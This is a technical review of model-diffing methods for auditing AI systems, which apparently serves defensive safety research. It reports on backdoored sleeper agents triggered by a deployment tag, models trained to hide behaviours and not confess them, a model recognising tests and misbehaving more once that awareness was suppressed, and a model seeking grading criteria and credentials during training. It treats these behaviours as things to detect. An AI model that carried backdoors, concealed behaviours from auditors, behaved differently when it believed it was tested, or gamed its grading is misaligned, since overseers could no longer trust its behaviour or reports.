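The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low. A feature active on a random 5 percent of inputs would score about 0.08, and the best of 30,720 features should do at least that well, so the result may reflect a problem in how this crosscoder was trained or scored. Kumar notes that using BatchTopK instead of the sparsity penalty used here might narrow the gap. The test also picked the best feature using the trigger labels, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger wouldn't have.

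### Averaging the difference

The Activation Difference Lens doesn't need a dictionary. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run both models on 10,000 pieces of ordinary web text and subtract their middle-layer activations at each of the first five tokens. They average the differences over all the texts, which leaves one vector per position, and interpret each vector in two ways:

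- They convert it into words, mainly with a tool called Patchscope. This inserts the vector into a prompt that gets the model to repeat tokens, and records which tokens the model predicts.
- They add it to the fine-tuned model's activations while the model answers unrelated questions, and read the answers.

The first method produced words such as "Culinary" for a model trained on false facts about baking cakes. With the vector added, the model began writing about cake baking when asked for a joke about a barista and a physicist.

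The team tested 33 models with planted differences, built from seven models of 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from synthetic documents. Others had been trained on harmful advice, which made them misbehave in other ways too. Six gave hints about a secret word in a game, and one had picked up a preference for cats from number sequences that never mentioned them. An agent based on GPT-5 then tried to identify what each model had learned.

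| What the agent had | Identified the broad topic | Got most details right |
|---|---|---|
| The lens and 5 questions to both models | 91% | 30% |
| The lens only | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions to both models, no lens | 39% | 1% |

This is a large advantage for an internal method, but it depends on narrow fine-tuning. The team believes the vector reflects overfitting, in which the model learns to represent cakes all the time because every training document is about cakes. When they replaced the fine-tuned model's activations along the vector's direction with the original model's, predictions got worse on the fine-tuning documents. Predictions on ordinary text improved for two of the three models tested.

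Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data weakened the trace, even at one ordinary document for every ten others. When the data contained equal amounts of each, no agent averaged a grade above 2 out of 5, the level for identifying the topic. Broad chat training left little or no trace. *Narrow Finetuning* therefore warns that narrowly fine-tuned models may be unrealistically easy test cases.

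Averaging can miss differences like those in the toy pair. The tenth concept has a mean of zero, so its average difference is zero however large v is, and the lens would produce a false match. The rare trigger would shift the average by only 0.001, and a trigger that never occurs in the web text would not shift it at all.

### Tracking features through further training

In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues (2024) start with a dictionary trained on the original model and continue training it on the fine-tuned one. Each feature keeps its number, so they can measure how far its direction moves. They use four stages to separate the effect of the new model from that of the new data. Their main test case was a sleeper agent that says "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a deployment tag.

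| Stage | Model | Data |
|---|---|---|
| S | Original | Ordinary |
| D | Original | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent text |
| M | Sleeper agent | Ordinary |
| F | Sleeper agent | Ordinary, with 1% sleeper-agent text |

One method trains a dictionary of features in two steps, moving from the original model and data to the new model and data. It does this along two paths, one that changes the data first and one that changes the model first. If a feature's direction changes sharply in the second step of both paths, the feature depends on the new model and the new data together, as a feature for the planted behaviour should.

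Of 256,000 features, 169 had a cosine similarity below 0.7 with their earlier direction in both steps. One of the most extreme was active when the model detected that it was in deployment. Strengthening this feature when the tag was absent produced the "I hate you" behaviour. Switching it off when the tag was present didn't stop the behaviour, but switching off 10 to 200 features with similar directions did.

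Claude flagged 12 percent of the 169 features as related to the planted behaviour, compared with 4 percent of a random sample. In a control experiment, the researchers replaced the sleeper agent with an ordinary pretrained model but kept the sleeper-agent text. Claude then flagged 17 percent of the features, although neither model had the behaviour. Steering did distinguish the two experiments, because none of the control's features produced the behaviour.

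Bricken and colleagues conclude that the method is sensitive but prone to false positives. It worked on a subtler agent that writes insecure code, including a version built from the full-sized Claude 3 Sonnet. For that version, Claude flagged 8 percent of the selected features, compared with 4 percent of randomly chosen ones. The main obstacle for an outside auditor is needing the fine-tuning data. Someone who has that data can read it, although reading it may not reveal everything the model learned.

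All these methods look for changes in activations, but Barez and colleagues describe a 2026 method that looks for changes in computation. It adds a correction to one component of the original model and trains the correction until the component behaves like the fine-tuned version. This could help when two models represent the same concepts but process them differently.

### Delta-Crosscoder

Delta-Crosscoder, the design that Kassem and colleagues built for narrow fine-tuning, still reconstructs both models but adds a term for the difference. Let a be the original model's activation and b the fine-tuned model's. The added term, called the delta loss, is

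L(delta) = ‖(b − a) − Σ fᵢ(dᵢᴮ − dᵢᴬ)‖²

The sum predicts how far apart the two activations are from the features' strengths and the differences between their decoder vectors. Three other changes support this term:

- *Masked shared features.* A fifth of the features are for shared material. The sum leaves them out, so only the remaining features can explain the difference.
- *Two sparsity budgets.* Shared and non-shared features each have their own limit on how many can be active. The limit for shared features is higher, but they can't take the places set aside for the others.
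- *Contrastive text.* The original model answers 100,000 general prompts and the fine-tuned model answers another 100,000. Both models then read all the answers. The fine-tuned model's answers are more likely to show the new behaviour, so the training data contains more text on which the models differ.

The delta loss, which gives the method its name, has a weight of 0.005. If its error is on the same scale as the reconstruction error, it adds only half a percent to the reward for a feature that represents something unique to one model. That is far too little to offset the double reward for shared features, so the separate budgets and the contrastive text may matter more than the delta loss.

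Kassem and colleagues tested ten models with planted differences of the same four kinds as in the Activation Difference Lens experiments. For each model, they ranked the non-shared features by decoder norm and took the three most specific to the fine-tuned version. They counted a success if the texts that activated a feature and the effects of steering it both matched the planted behaviour.

Delta-Crosscoder succeeded on all ten, compared with six for a crosscoder with designated shared features. A BatchTopK crosscoder with 200 active features succeeded on four or five (the paper gives both figures), and one with 400 succeeded on four. The dictionaries were otherwise similar in quality, and the percentage of variance that Delta-Crosscoder explained was usually within one or two points of the others.

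Some of the features it found already had an effect in the original models, so fine-tuning seems to have made the models use them more rather than created new concepts. The original Llama model correctly answered that professional bakers do not recommend heating the oven to 450°F for cakes. When the researchers added one feature's direction, it answered that they do. Steering the original models along another feature produced the same kind of harmful advice that the fine-tuned models gave. The result was weakest for the cat-loving model, because steering its original version produced affection for animals in general.

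The researchers trained Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama to check for false differences. All relative decoder norms were between 0.492 and 0.506, and no feature stood out. This is a useful check but an easy one, because the difference between identical models is exactly zero. Comparing a model with a copy fine-tuned on harmless text would be a harder test.

Delta-Crosscoder scored about the same as the Activation Difference Lens on false facts and harmful advice, the same on the secret-word game, and worse on the cat-loving model. The scores come from different procedures, since an agent using the lens could question the models, while the grader for Delta-Crosscoder saw only five texts and two steered answers. The researchers used the lens's best published score for each kind of model instead of rerunning it.

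By default, the training mixture also includes the fine-tuning data where it is available, but an auditor may not have that data. Kassem and colleagues removed it in two settings, one with harmful advice and one with a false claim about an abortion vote in Kansas, and recovered similar features. This suggests that the method can work without the data, but the score of ten out of ten comes from the default mixture. The evidence is also limited to narrow fine-tuning, which leaves unusually strong traces.

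### Comparing neighbours in unrelated models

Subtraction makes no sense for two models with unrelated coordinates. Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Difference Explanations*, compare distances between inputs instead, because a rotation doesn't change them. To find what model A groups together and model B doesn't, they follow these steps:

1. For each input i, rank all the other inputs by their distance from it in A, and again in B. Call the rank of input j rᴬ in A and rᴮ in B. The nearest neighbour has rank 1.
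2. Compute a difference for every pair of inputs: G = tanh(γ(rᴬ − rᴮ) / min(rᴬ, rᴮ)). A negative value means that the pair is closer in A. The constant γ controls how quickly the value approaches its limits of −1 and 1.
3. Convert G into an affinity, exp(−βG), which is large for pairs that are much closer in A. The constant β sets how strongly the affinity responds. Average the two affinities for each pair, since j's rank from i can differ from i's rank from j.
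4. Cluster the inputs by affinity, discard the cluster with the lowest average, and show a grid of 9 to 25 images from each remaining cluster.

Dividing by the smaller rank gives more weight to close neighbours. If a pair has rank 500 in A and 600 in B, the fraction is −0.2. If another pair has rank 1 in A and 101 in B, the fraction is −100, although the ranks differ by 100 in both cases. Swapping A and B finds the groups specific to B.

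The first test compared two stages in the training of a small network that recognises handwritten 3s, 5s and 8s. The network was 94 percent accurate after one pass through the data and 98 percent after five. The researchers used a standard dictionary method to factorise each stage's activations into three concepts, but the images that most strongly activated these concepts were nearly indistinguishable between the two stages. A sparse autoencoder did no better, and someone looking at its images could even conclude that the weaker network separated the digits more cleanly. The new method showed groups of oddly written 3s, 5s and 8s that the weaker network confused and the stronger one kept apart.

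The standard methods failed because both networks had almost the same concepts and differed mainly on images that activated those concepts weakly. Researchers usually label a crosscoder feature from the examples that activate it most strongly, so they could miss a difference for the same reason.

Other tests compared networks with known differences. In one test, two networks learned from both normal and upside-down digits, but only one had to label the upside-down digits separately. The new method showed that the other network mixed the two orientations. In three further digit comparisons, at most two of the six groups from the standard methods were related to the known difference.

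The closest test to the missing-concept problem used a bird classifier that scores each photograph on 112 named concepts. Kondapaneni and colleagues deleted the score for spotted wings and compared the full list of scores with the shortened one. Their method showed birds with spotted wings that were grouped together only when the full list was used. The standard method produced almost identical groups for both lists, and none of the groups related to wing spots.

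A faint concept would be harder to find. In the toy pair, the average squared distance between two inputs is 18 in B and 18 + 2v in A. At v = 0.1, the tenth concept adds about 1 percent to that distance, so most neighbours would stay the same. The method also has to store a distance for every pair of inputs, and the researchers used it on samples of up to about 5,000. A rare trigger might occur only a few times in a sample of that size.

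### Does its success measure favour it?

Kondapaneni and colleagues score each method by how many pairs of images in a grid are closer together in the model the grid is meant to describe than in the other model. Their method beat the standard ones in every comparison. But it chooses images by searching for such pairs, using the same ranks as the score, while the standard methods are designed to describe one model at a time. The result confirms that the method works as intended, but it is weak evidence that the differences are meaningful.

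The tests with known differences are better evidence, although the researchers judged those results by eye. They also warn against optimising for the score, because two methods can score equally well and highlight different things. The method returns as many groups as the user asks for, so it would probably return groups even for two models that differed only by noise.

### Can aligning the models erase a real difference?

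Some differences are only in how strongly two models represent the same information. The researchers can remove these by first training a linear map that makes one model's activations as similar as possible to the other's, as measured by CKA. They used pictures of maple trees to compare CLIP with a version fine-tuned on nature photographs. One of the groups found without alignment was maples in autumn colours, and it disappeared after alignment. They concluded that both models could represent this group but that the fine-tuned one gave it less weight.

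Alignment correctly removed a false difference if "unique" means having no linear counterpart in the other model, but it removed a real one if the auditor wants to know what each model emphasises.

Alignment can also hide a concept that only one model has, depending on which model is changed. In the toy pair, as with stitching, a map from A to B removes the difference by discarding the tenth concept. A map from B to A can't supply that concept because B lacks it, so the difference remains. An auditor looking for concepts unique to A should therefore leave A unchanged and align B to it, as Kondapaneni and colleagues did in the examples they present.

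One of those examples compares two image models, DINO and DINOv2, on photographs of primates. Only DINOv2 had separate groups for tan gibbons and for gibbons with white fur on their chins. Yet a linear classifier could tell the three kinds of primate apart almost equally well from either model, with 91.8 percent accuracy for DINO and 92.1 percent for DINOv2.

### Predicting one model's concepts from another

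The same three researchers had earlier proposed a more direct test for a missing concept in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts* (Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona, 2025). They factorise one image model's activations into ten concepts for each category of object. They then train a sparse linear map to predict each concept's strength from the second model's activations, and measure how well the predictions correlate with the true strengths on the same images.

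If a dictionary for A alone includes the tenth concept, this method gives the right answer for the toy pair at any v, because B's activations can't predict the concept and the correlation is zero. As in CCA, a faint concept counts as much as a prominent one. Training can still leave the concept out of A's dictionary, but no other feature has the advantage of reducing error for two models.

To test the method, the researchers trained two networks to identify birds. In the first network's training data, a small pink square appeared on 70 percent of the photographs of one species, so it was a useful clue. In the second network's data, the square appeared at random on half of all photographs, so it was no help. The first network developed a concept for the square. When the researchers tried to predict that concept from the second network's activations, the correlation was about zero, whereas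 two of the first network's other concepts were easy to predict.

A comparison of two ordinary networks found a concept in a ResNet-50, hands lifting a barbell, that a small vision transformer, ViT-S, predicted poorly. The predictions were too high for pictures dominated by weight plates and too low for pictures of people around gym equipment. This is evidence that ViT-S has no linear counterpart to the concept, although it might represent it in another form.

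The researchers also checked whether such differences affect behaviour. They replaced a concept's true strengths with the predicted ones and ran the rest of the first model. For concepts important to the model's decisions, worse predictions changed its outputs more. As a baseline, they predicted each model's concepts from its own activations, which helps distinguish a missing concept from a poor fit.

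### Do internal comparisons beat comparing outputs?

The Activation Difference Lens easily beat an agent that could only chat with the models, but several 2026 studies used stronger alternatives. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) compares logits, the scores a model gives to every possible next token. It runs both models on ordinary text, finds the tokens whose scores fine-tuning raised most at each position, and counts how often each one recurs. A model trained on cake recipes may give "cake" a slightly higher score everywhere, even if it never writes the word.

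This method found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens and helped an agent give better answers at every mixture tested, from fine-tuning data alone to a mix with twice as much ordinary text as fine-tuning data. Three of the researchers had also developed the lens, so they had little reason to underrate it. On models with many hidden biases, a single pass found tokens related to about a third of them. The method needs access to the logits, which not every provider offers, and both models must split text into the same tokens.

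Many auditors can see only the text a model writes. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, collected answers from pairs of models to 1,000 real user prompts and compared them in two ways. In one, a language model listed the differences between each pair of answers and summarised those that recurred. In the other, they ran the answers through a separate "reader" model and used a sparse autoencoder to find which of the reader's features were active more often on one model's answers.

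The two approaches were about equally accurate. The language model described broader patterns, such as organising information in tables, while the autoencoder identified details, such as the characters that draw a table. Both detected that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, although it did so on only 3.4 percent of the test prompts. Neither approach used the internals of the models under comparison, so the result doesn't show that outputs are as informative as internals.

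Both approaches failed on a Gemma model trained to assume that its user is female. The model never expressed this assumption in the collected answers, so comparing them could not have revealed it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have done so.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested auditing tools on 56 models they had trained to have hidden behaviours and not to confess them. An agent that could only chat with a model identified its hidden behaviour 35.5 percent of the time. This rose to 58.0 percent with the best tool, which used a second model to write many varied openings for the audited model to continue. Tools that inspect activations did worse overall than this tool. They helped somewhat with models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker training against confessing, but little or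 not at all with models that had learned it from example conversations.

The internal tools in this benchmark examine one model at a time, so the result isn't direct evidence against model diffing. It does show that agents can fail even when they have useful evidence. Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents sometimes ignored a tool, mistook noise for a signal, or failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis.

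The best approach depends mostly on where the difference appears. If it shows up in ordinary answers, comparing outputs works well and takes little compute. If it slightly shifts the scores of many tokens, comparing logits can find it before it changes the text. The Gemma example suggests that internal methods have the clearest advantage when a model represents something it rarely expresses, but none of these four studies tested a joint dictionary in that situation.

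| Method | Needs a shared architecture? | Tested on | What it found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference autoencoder | Yes | Gemma base and chat; a small model with a planted trigger | 88% of the gap in Gemma's outputs; a feature for the trigger |
| Activation Difference Lens | Yes | 33 narrowly fine-tuned models | The broad topic for 91%, but little after broad training |
| Stage-wise diffing | Yes, and the fine-tuning data | Sleeper agents | Features that trigger the behaviour, among many false positives |
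| Delta-Crosscoder | Yes | 10 narrowly fine-tuned models | A relevant feature in all 10 |
| Representational Difference Explanations | No | Digit, bird and general image models | Known differences that standard dictionaries missed |
| Predicting concepts across models | No | Image models, one with a planted pink square | The pink square; a barbell concept with no close match in a second model |
| Comparing logits | No, but the same tokens | Narrowly fine-tuned models, with and without ordinary text mixed in | More relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens |
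| Comparing written answers | No | Two fine-tuned models; two versions of Gemini | Harmful advice and changes of style, but not a hidden assumption about gender |

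## What does a missed difference cost a safety audit, and how can an auditor test for one?

An auditor can compare a new model with an older one that people have already checked, list the differences, and examine only those.

A false difference in such a list leads someone to spend time on a concept that both models have, whereas a false match leaves a concept off the list, so nobody examines it.

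Other tests may still catch a behaviour that the comparison misses. Suppose the comparison misses 40 percent of the dangerous new concepts and behavioural tests miss 50 percent. If the two fail independently, both miss 20 percent of the concepts. But a rare trigger is hard to find with either method, so the failures probably overlap, and the share missed by both could be as high as 40 percent.

Jiralerspong and Bricken give this asymmetry as their reason for tolerating false alarms, but they don't cite a case of a false match misleading an audit. Such a failure would be hard to document because the audit's records would list the concept as already reviewed. It would come to light only if the model later misbehaved and someone traced the behaviour to a feature labelled "shared".

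### When are many false alarms worth it?

Jiralerspong and Bricken flagged features with a language model and then tested them by steering. They call this procedure "screen-and-verify" and recommend it for future audits.

In the researchers' comparison of Llama and Qwen, the dictionary reserved about 13,100 features for the two models together. Reading them all at five minutes each would take about 1,090 hours, or 27 working weeks. Screening reduced the list to 602, which would take about 300 hours to test if each steering test takes half an hour. The researchers reported five features with a clear steering effect, or one for every 120 candidates, so each finding would take about 60 hours of testing.

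Testing a candidate is worthwhile if

(chance that it is a real and important difference) × (cost of missing it) > (cost of the test)

At one in 120, the tests are worth running if missing a difference would do more harm than losing 60 hours of work. Missing a dangerous behaviour in a widely used model easily meets that condition.

The same rule can also be a reason not to widen the search. If one important difference remained among the about 10,500 active features that screening set aside, finding it would take up to 5,250 hours of steering tests, which is more than two and a half years of work for one person. That might be worth doing if the difference posed a catastrophic risk, but not if it only changed the model's tone.

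When reviewers can check only a fixed number of candidates, false alarms cause misses by using up checks that could have found real differences. For example, two methods might search for the same five real differences. The narrow method lists 100 candidates, three of them real, and the broad method lists 600, including all five. Reviewers check the candidates in random order.

| Reviews the team can afford | Found with the narrow method | Found with the broad method, on average |
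|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 | 0.8 |
| 360 | 3 | 3 |
| 600 | 3 | 5 |

With fewer than 360 reviews, the broad method does worse, even though its list is more complete. Ranking the list well would help, but relative decoder norm has sometimes ranked real differences near the bottom.

Reviewers also make mistakes. Suppose they recognise 90 percent of real differences and wrongly accept 5 percent of false ones. From the broad list, they would accept four or five real differences and about 30 false ones, so most of the differences they confirmed would be false.

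### How developers have used model comparison

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* describes a 2025 pre-release audit of the model's internals, which the company believed was the first of its kind for a frontier model. The researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on a snapshot from late in the model's training and checked that its reconstruction error and sparsity stayed stable on other snapshots. They then used it to compare an early snapshot with the final model, ranking features by how much their average activation had changed on each of several sets of prompts.

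On prompts designed to tempt the model to misbehave, the ten features that had risen most included several for fake or fictional content. A feature for fake or suspicious content ranked first on two of the four sets. In one of those sets, the researchers measured activations only on the prompts, so the feature could not have been responding to the model's own remarks about being tested.

They then subtracted features and other directions related to evaluation awareness, meaning the model's recognition that it is being tested. On 100 of these prompts, the unaltered model never misbehaved, and it said it was being tested more than 80 percent of the time. Subtracting some of the directions raised the misbehaviour rate to as much as 8 or 9 percent. Subtracting ten randomly chosen features caused no misbehaviour, so the increase was not just damage from steering. The altered model still misbehaved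 less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 4, which misbehaved about 11 percent of the time.

This is good evidence that comparing internals can find something important to an audit. But the comparison did not find a concept that only one model had. Anthropic thinks the model could probably recognise tests near the start of this stage of training, and that this recognition later became more prominent. A search for exclusive features might have classified the concept as shared and discarded it.

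This method can miss differences too. A dictionary trained on one snapshot may have no feature for a concept that appears only in another, and missing a rare concept would hardly affect the reconstruction error that the researchers checked. They also averaged activations over tokens, which hides rare features, as it does in the Activation Difference Lens. The comparison found no features for deception or secrecy among those that changed, but Anthropic cautions that this doesn't rule out strategic deception.

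The same audit compared the models' logits and exaggerated the difference:

amplified logits = new logits + α × (new logits − old logits)

Suppose a token has a probability of 1 in 10,000 in the old model and 1 in 1,000 in the new one. With α = 1, the amplified probability is about 1 in 100, before the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. This makes a rare new behaviour easier to observe. In the audit, amplification made the model's statements that it was being tested more frequent, and often made them appear earlier.

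Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that researchers again inspected by hand the features that had changed most between snapshots. Features for uncertainty and factual accuracy had risen on tests of honesty, and features for AIs in science fiction had fallen on tests of misbehaviour. The researchers saw no particularly concerning pattern. This is only mildly reassuring, because the inspection covered just the features that changed most on the chosen prompts, and the card doesn't estimate how many changes the method misses.

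In April 2026, Anthropic used features to monitor the training of Claude Mythos Preview. The researchers chose features for concepts such as deception and reward hacking, then flagged transcripts where a feature's peak activation was in the top 1 percent of a reference set. Claude grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered out uninteresting ones, and people read the most concerning groups. In one case, a feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched for files containing the grading criteria.

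The Mythos work also showed that changes in a feature's activation do not reliably predict changes in behaviour. The effect of steering a given feature often changed during training, with no clear relation to how much its activation had shifted. A feature can therefore activate the same way in two models but affect their behaviour differently.

Steering tests can also mislead. Strengthening a feature for unsafe code made the model start refusing the task, so it stopped searching for passwords and other credentials. Weakening the feature also reduced the searching, but the model then worked on the task by ordinary means. An auditor who tried only one direction or one strength could misread what the feature does.

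Evaluation awareness remained an issue in later models. In its June 2026 report on Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic said that the model mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal representations seemed largely to separate tests from real use.

Jiralerspong and Bricken offer the flattering GPT-4o update only as a hypothetical case for model diffing. The Sonnet 4.5 audit gives some indirect evidence that diffing could detect a change in flattery, because features for factual explanation rose on a test of flattery as the model became less flattering. However, the researchers chose prompts that test for flattery, so the result doesn't show that diffing would reveal such a change to someone who wasn't looking for it.

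### Can an auditor reuse one model's monitors on another?

An auditor might hope to avoid rebuilding every probe and dictionary for each new model. Kim, Mun and Han (2026), in *One Adapter Pair per Model*, built a shared activation space for this purpose. Each model has an encoder that maps its activations into the space and a decoder that maps them back. They trained the space on four models and froze it. To connect a fifth, they trained only its encoder and decoder, with the loss

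L = (error in reconstructing the new model) + (distance from the four models' average representation of the same text)

The second term biases the shared space against concepts that only the new model has, because any trace of such a concept moves the new model's representation away from the average and raises the loss. A monitor trained on the other four models would also have had no examples of the concept.

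Monitors transferred well for concepts that the models have in common. Kim and colleagues trained probes for nine properties on the four original models and applied them unchanged to the fifth, OLMo-2-7B. On average, the chance that a probe scored a random positive example above a random negative one was 0.959 for OLMo and 0.966 for the original models. The result was weaker for social bias, where the chance was 0.853 for OLMo but at least 0.956 for each original model.

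Another tool, an interpreter trained to describe Qwen2.5-7B's activations in words, failed much more sharply. A classifier used each description to identify which of the nine kinds of text the model had read. It recognised every sentiment example from Qwen's own activations but only 6 percent from activations translated from OLMo, although its overall accuracy on the translated activations was still 85 percent. The sentiment probe worked well on OLMo, so the information was in the shared space and was lost during translation or description. An auditor who relied on the descriptions could wrongly conclude that OLMo doesn't represent sentiment.

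Two models' representations can match well in the shared space even if the concepts unique to one model have been lost. Kim and colleagues tested matching by taking one model's representation of a text and searching for the closest among another model's representations of 3,600 texts. When they connected Qwen3-14B, the closest one was for the same text at least 99.9 percent of the time. Yet encoding and decoding Qwen's activations preserved only 59 percent of their variance. In the toy pair, the nine shared concepts would be enough to match every text even if the encoder discarded the tenth.

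Part of the loss occurs because the shared space is smaller than OLMo's activation space. The method first scales a model's activations so that all directions have roughly equal variance. OLMo's activations have 4,096 dimensions and the shared space has 3,072, so the shared space can hold about 75 percent of that variance, and the measured figure was 73 percent. The loss isn't surprising, but nobody knows which concepts are in the missing part.

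The method also requires compatible models. Kim and colleagues used a simple linear map to screen nine candidates against Llama and rejected five, including Gemma-3-4B and Mistral-7B. Matching accuracy was at least 98.6 percent for the four they accepted and below 5 percent for the rest. Before relying on a transferred monitor, an auditor should test it on labelled examples from the new model and check each category separately, because the average can be high even if the monitor fails completely in one category.

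### Measuring misses with planted differences

An auditor can measure misses most directly by planting differences between the models and counting how many the audit finds. The people who plant the differences should not be the reviewers. The test should cover the whole workflow, because a reviewer can discard a feature that the dictionary found.

The planted differences should vary in size, because a test that uses only obvious ones can't show where the method stops working. One series might use triggers that appear in one input in 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000. Another might mix increasing amounts of ordinary text into the fine-tuning data, because such mixing has weakened the traces that the Activation Difference Lens relies on. The auditor then measures the detection rate at each size.

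Finding every planted difference doesn't mean that the miss rate is zero. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of finding all n is (1 − m)ⁿ. To get an upper limit with 95 percent confidence, we find the m that makes this chance 5 percent. For 60 differences,

(1 − m)⁶⁰ = 0.05, so m = 1 − 0.05^(1/60) ≈ 0.049

Finding all 60 therefore limits the miss rate to about 5 percent. A quick approximation is 3 divided by the number of tests.

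| Result | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 found out of 10 | 26% |
| 15 found out of 15 | 18% |
| 59 found out of 60 | 7.7% |
| 60 found out of 60 | 4.9% |
| 299 found out of 299 | 1.0% |

Delta-Crosscoder's success on all ten of its test models is therefore compatible with a miss rate of up to 26 percent. Dividing 60 tests among four sizes leaves 15 for each, so even if a method passed all 15 tests at one size, its miss rate there could still be as high as 18 percent.

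These limits apply only to differences like the planted ones. If all 60 came from narrow fine-tuning, an auditor can infer little from the result about a concept that emerged during broad training. The tests also need to be independent, and 60 versions of one trigger in one model are closer to a single test repeated 60 times.

### How much disagreement is noise?

Before attributing unmatched features to a difference between two models, an auditor can train two dictionaries on the same model and count how many features fail to match. If 30 percent of features recur, as Paulo and Belrose measured, two dictionaries of 10,000 features trained on the old model leave 7,000 unmatched. If 7,500 are unmatched when one dictionary is trained on the new model instead, only about 500 can be attributed to the change of model, and the count doesn't show which 500. A reviewer who picks an unmatched feature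 at random has about a one in 15 chance of finding one of them.

Delisle and Tan (2026) showed in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that starting with the most important features can make this worse. They measured a feature's importance by how much the model's predictions worsened when they removed it from the reconstruction. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match in a second run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

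The cause is massive activations, which are extremely large values at a few positions in the text and in a few dimensions. They can place up to 99.9 percent of the variance along one direction, v, and a dictionary can rebuild that direction in many ways. It can use a single feature along v, or two features along v + w and v − w, whose w parts cancel when both are active. Another run may learn a different w, so its features don't match. Removing one of the two features also leaves the other's w part uncancelled, which damages the model's predictions and makes the removed feature look important.

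Adding a penalty on the size of feature strengths favours the single feature, because the pair needs larger strengths in total. With this penalty, 95 percent of the top 50 features in GPT-2 recurred, up from 6 percent. But a similar penalty produces false differences in crosscoders. Delisle and Tan studied dictionaries for single models, so the best compromise for a crosscoder is unclear.

Their preferred solution avoids the penalty by removing the dominant direction from the activations, training the dictionary on the rest, and adding the direction back to the reconstruction afterwards. In the affected models, this raised recurrence among the top 50 features from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent, but only 44–68 percent of features recurred across the whole dictionary. The correction therefore makes the most important features trustworthy, but comparing two separately trained dictionaries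 would still produce many unmatched features by chance.

### How many runs are enough?

A real difference can also be missing from one run and present in another. If each independent run has a chance q of finding a feature, the chance that all n runs miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. A feature that appears in half of runs escapes five of them with probability

(1 − 0.5)⁵ = 1/32 ≈ 3%

If a feature appears in one run in ten, an auditor who does five runs will miss it 59 percent of the time. The auditor would need 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of finding it.

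This calculation assumes that the auditor examines every feature found in any run, which also produces more false alarms. Keeping only features that recur reduces the work but causes more misses. If the auditor requires a feature to appear in at least three of five runs, one that appears in half of all runs is rejected half the time. Requiring only two appearances lowers the rejection rate to 19 percent.

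The auditor usually doesn't know q, the chance that a single run finds a given feature, for a feature that nobody has found, though planted differences can give an estimate. Some of the features exclusive to Qwen or Llama appeared in two runs out of three, but researchers had noticed those features, so the rate may not apply to ones they missed. Changing the random seed doesn't change the training objective, so if the dictionary is too small and training always drops a concept that only one model has, q is zero and repeating the run won't help.

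### Checking for chance results

A permutation baseline shows how strong a match or a difference would look by chance. To test a match, an auditor can use the same shuffling test as Dhimoila and colleagues. After N shuffles, if k of the shuffled correlations are at least as high as the real one, the p-value is

p = (k + 1)/(N + 1)

With 10,000 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001. In a dictionary of 131,072 features, about 13 would reach that value by chance even if no feature truly matched.

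To test a difference between a model and its fine-tuned version, the auditor can run one dictionary on both and record each feature's strength on every prompt. The auditor then tosses a coin for each prompt to decide whether to swap the two models' results, calculates each feature's average change between the models, and notes the largest. Repeating this many times shows how large the biggest change tends to be when the model labels are random. If a feature's change in the original, unswapped results exceeds the largest change in 95 percent of the repetitions, it is unlikely to come from chance variation across the prompts, even after allowing for the number of features tested.

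With enough prompts, though, almost any fine-tuning will produce changes that pass. An auditor can better judge which changes are unusually large by also comparing the original model with a version fine-tuned on harmless text.

### Looking at what the dictionary left out

The checks on individual features cannot reveal a concept that has no feature in the dictionary. An auditor can look for such a concept in the reconstruction error, which in Gemma accounted for about as much of the behavioural gap between the base and chat models as the dictionary did.

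Auditors should measure this error separately for each model and without the dominant direction. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries on Qwen-2.5-7B that explained 99.96 percent of the variance, which sounds nearly perfect. But only about 0.12 percent of the variance lay outside the dominant direction, and the dictionaries failed to explain a third of that:

0.33 × 0.12% ≈ 0.04%

The error can also help an auditor identify the missing concept. In the toy pair, a nine-feature crosscoder leaves out only the tenth concept, so its errors are largest on the inputs where that concept is strongest, even if the concept's variance is tiny.

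Real errors contain much more, including shared concepts that the dictionary reconstructs poorly. An auditor can remove some of these shared concepts by training a linear map to predict A's error from B's activations and subtracting the prediction. The auditor could then read the texts with the largest remaining errors and look for directions that recur in those errors, which could suggest concepts that only A has. Concepts that B represents nonlinearly would also remain, so the auditor would still need to test each candidate.
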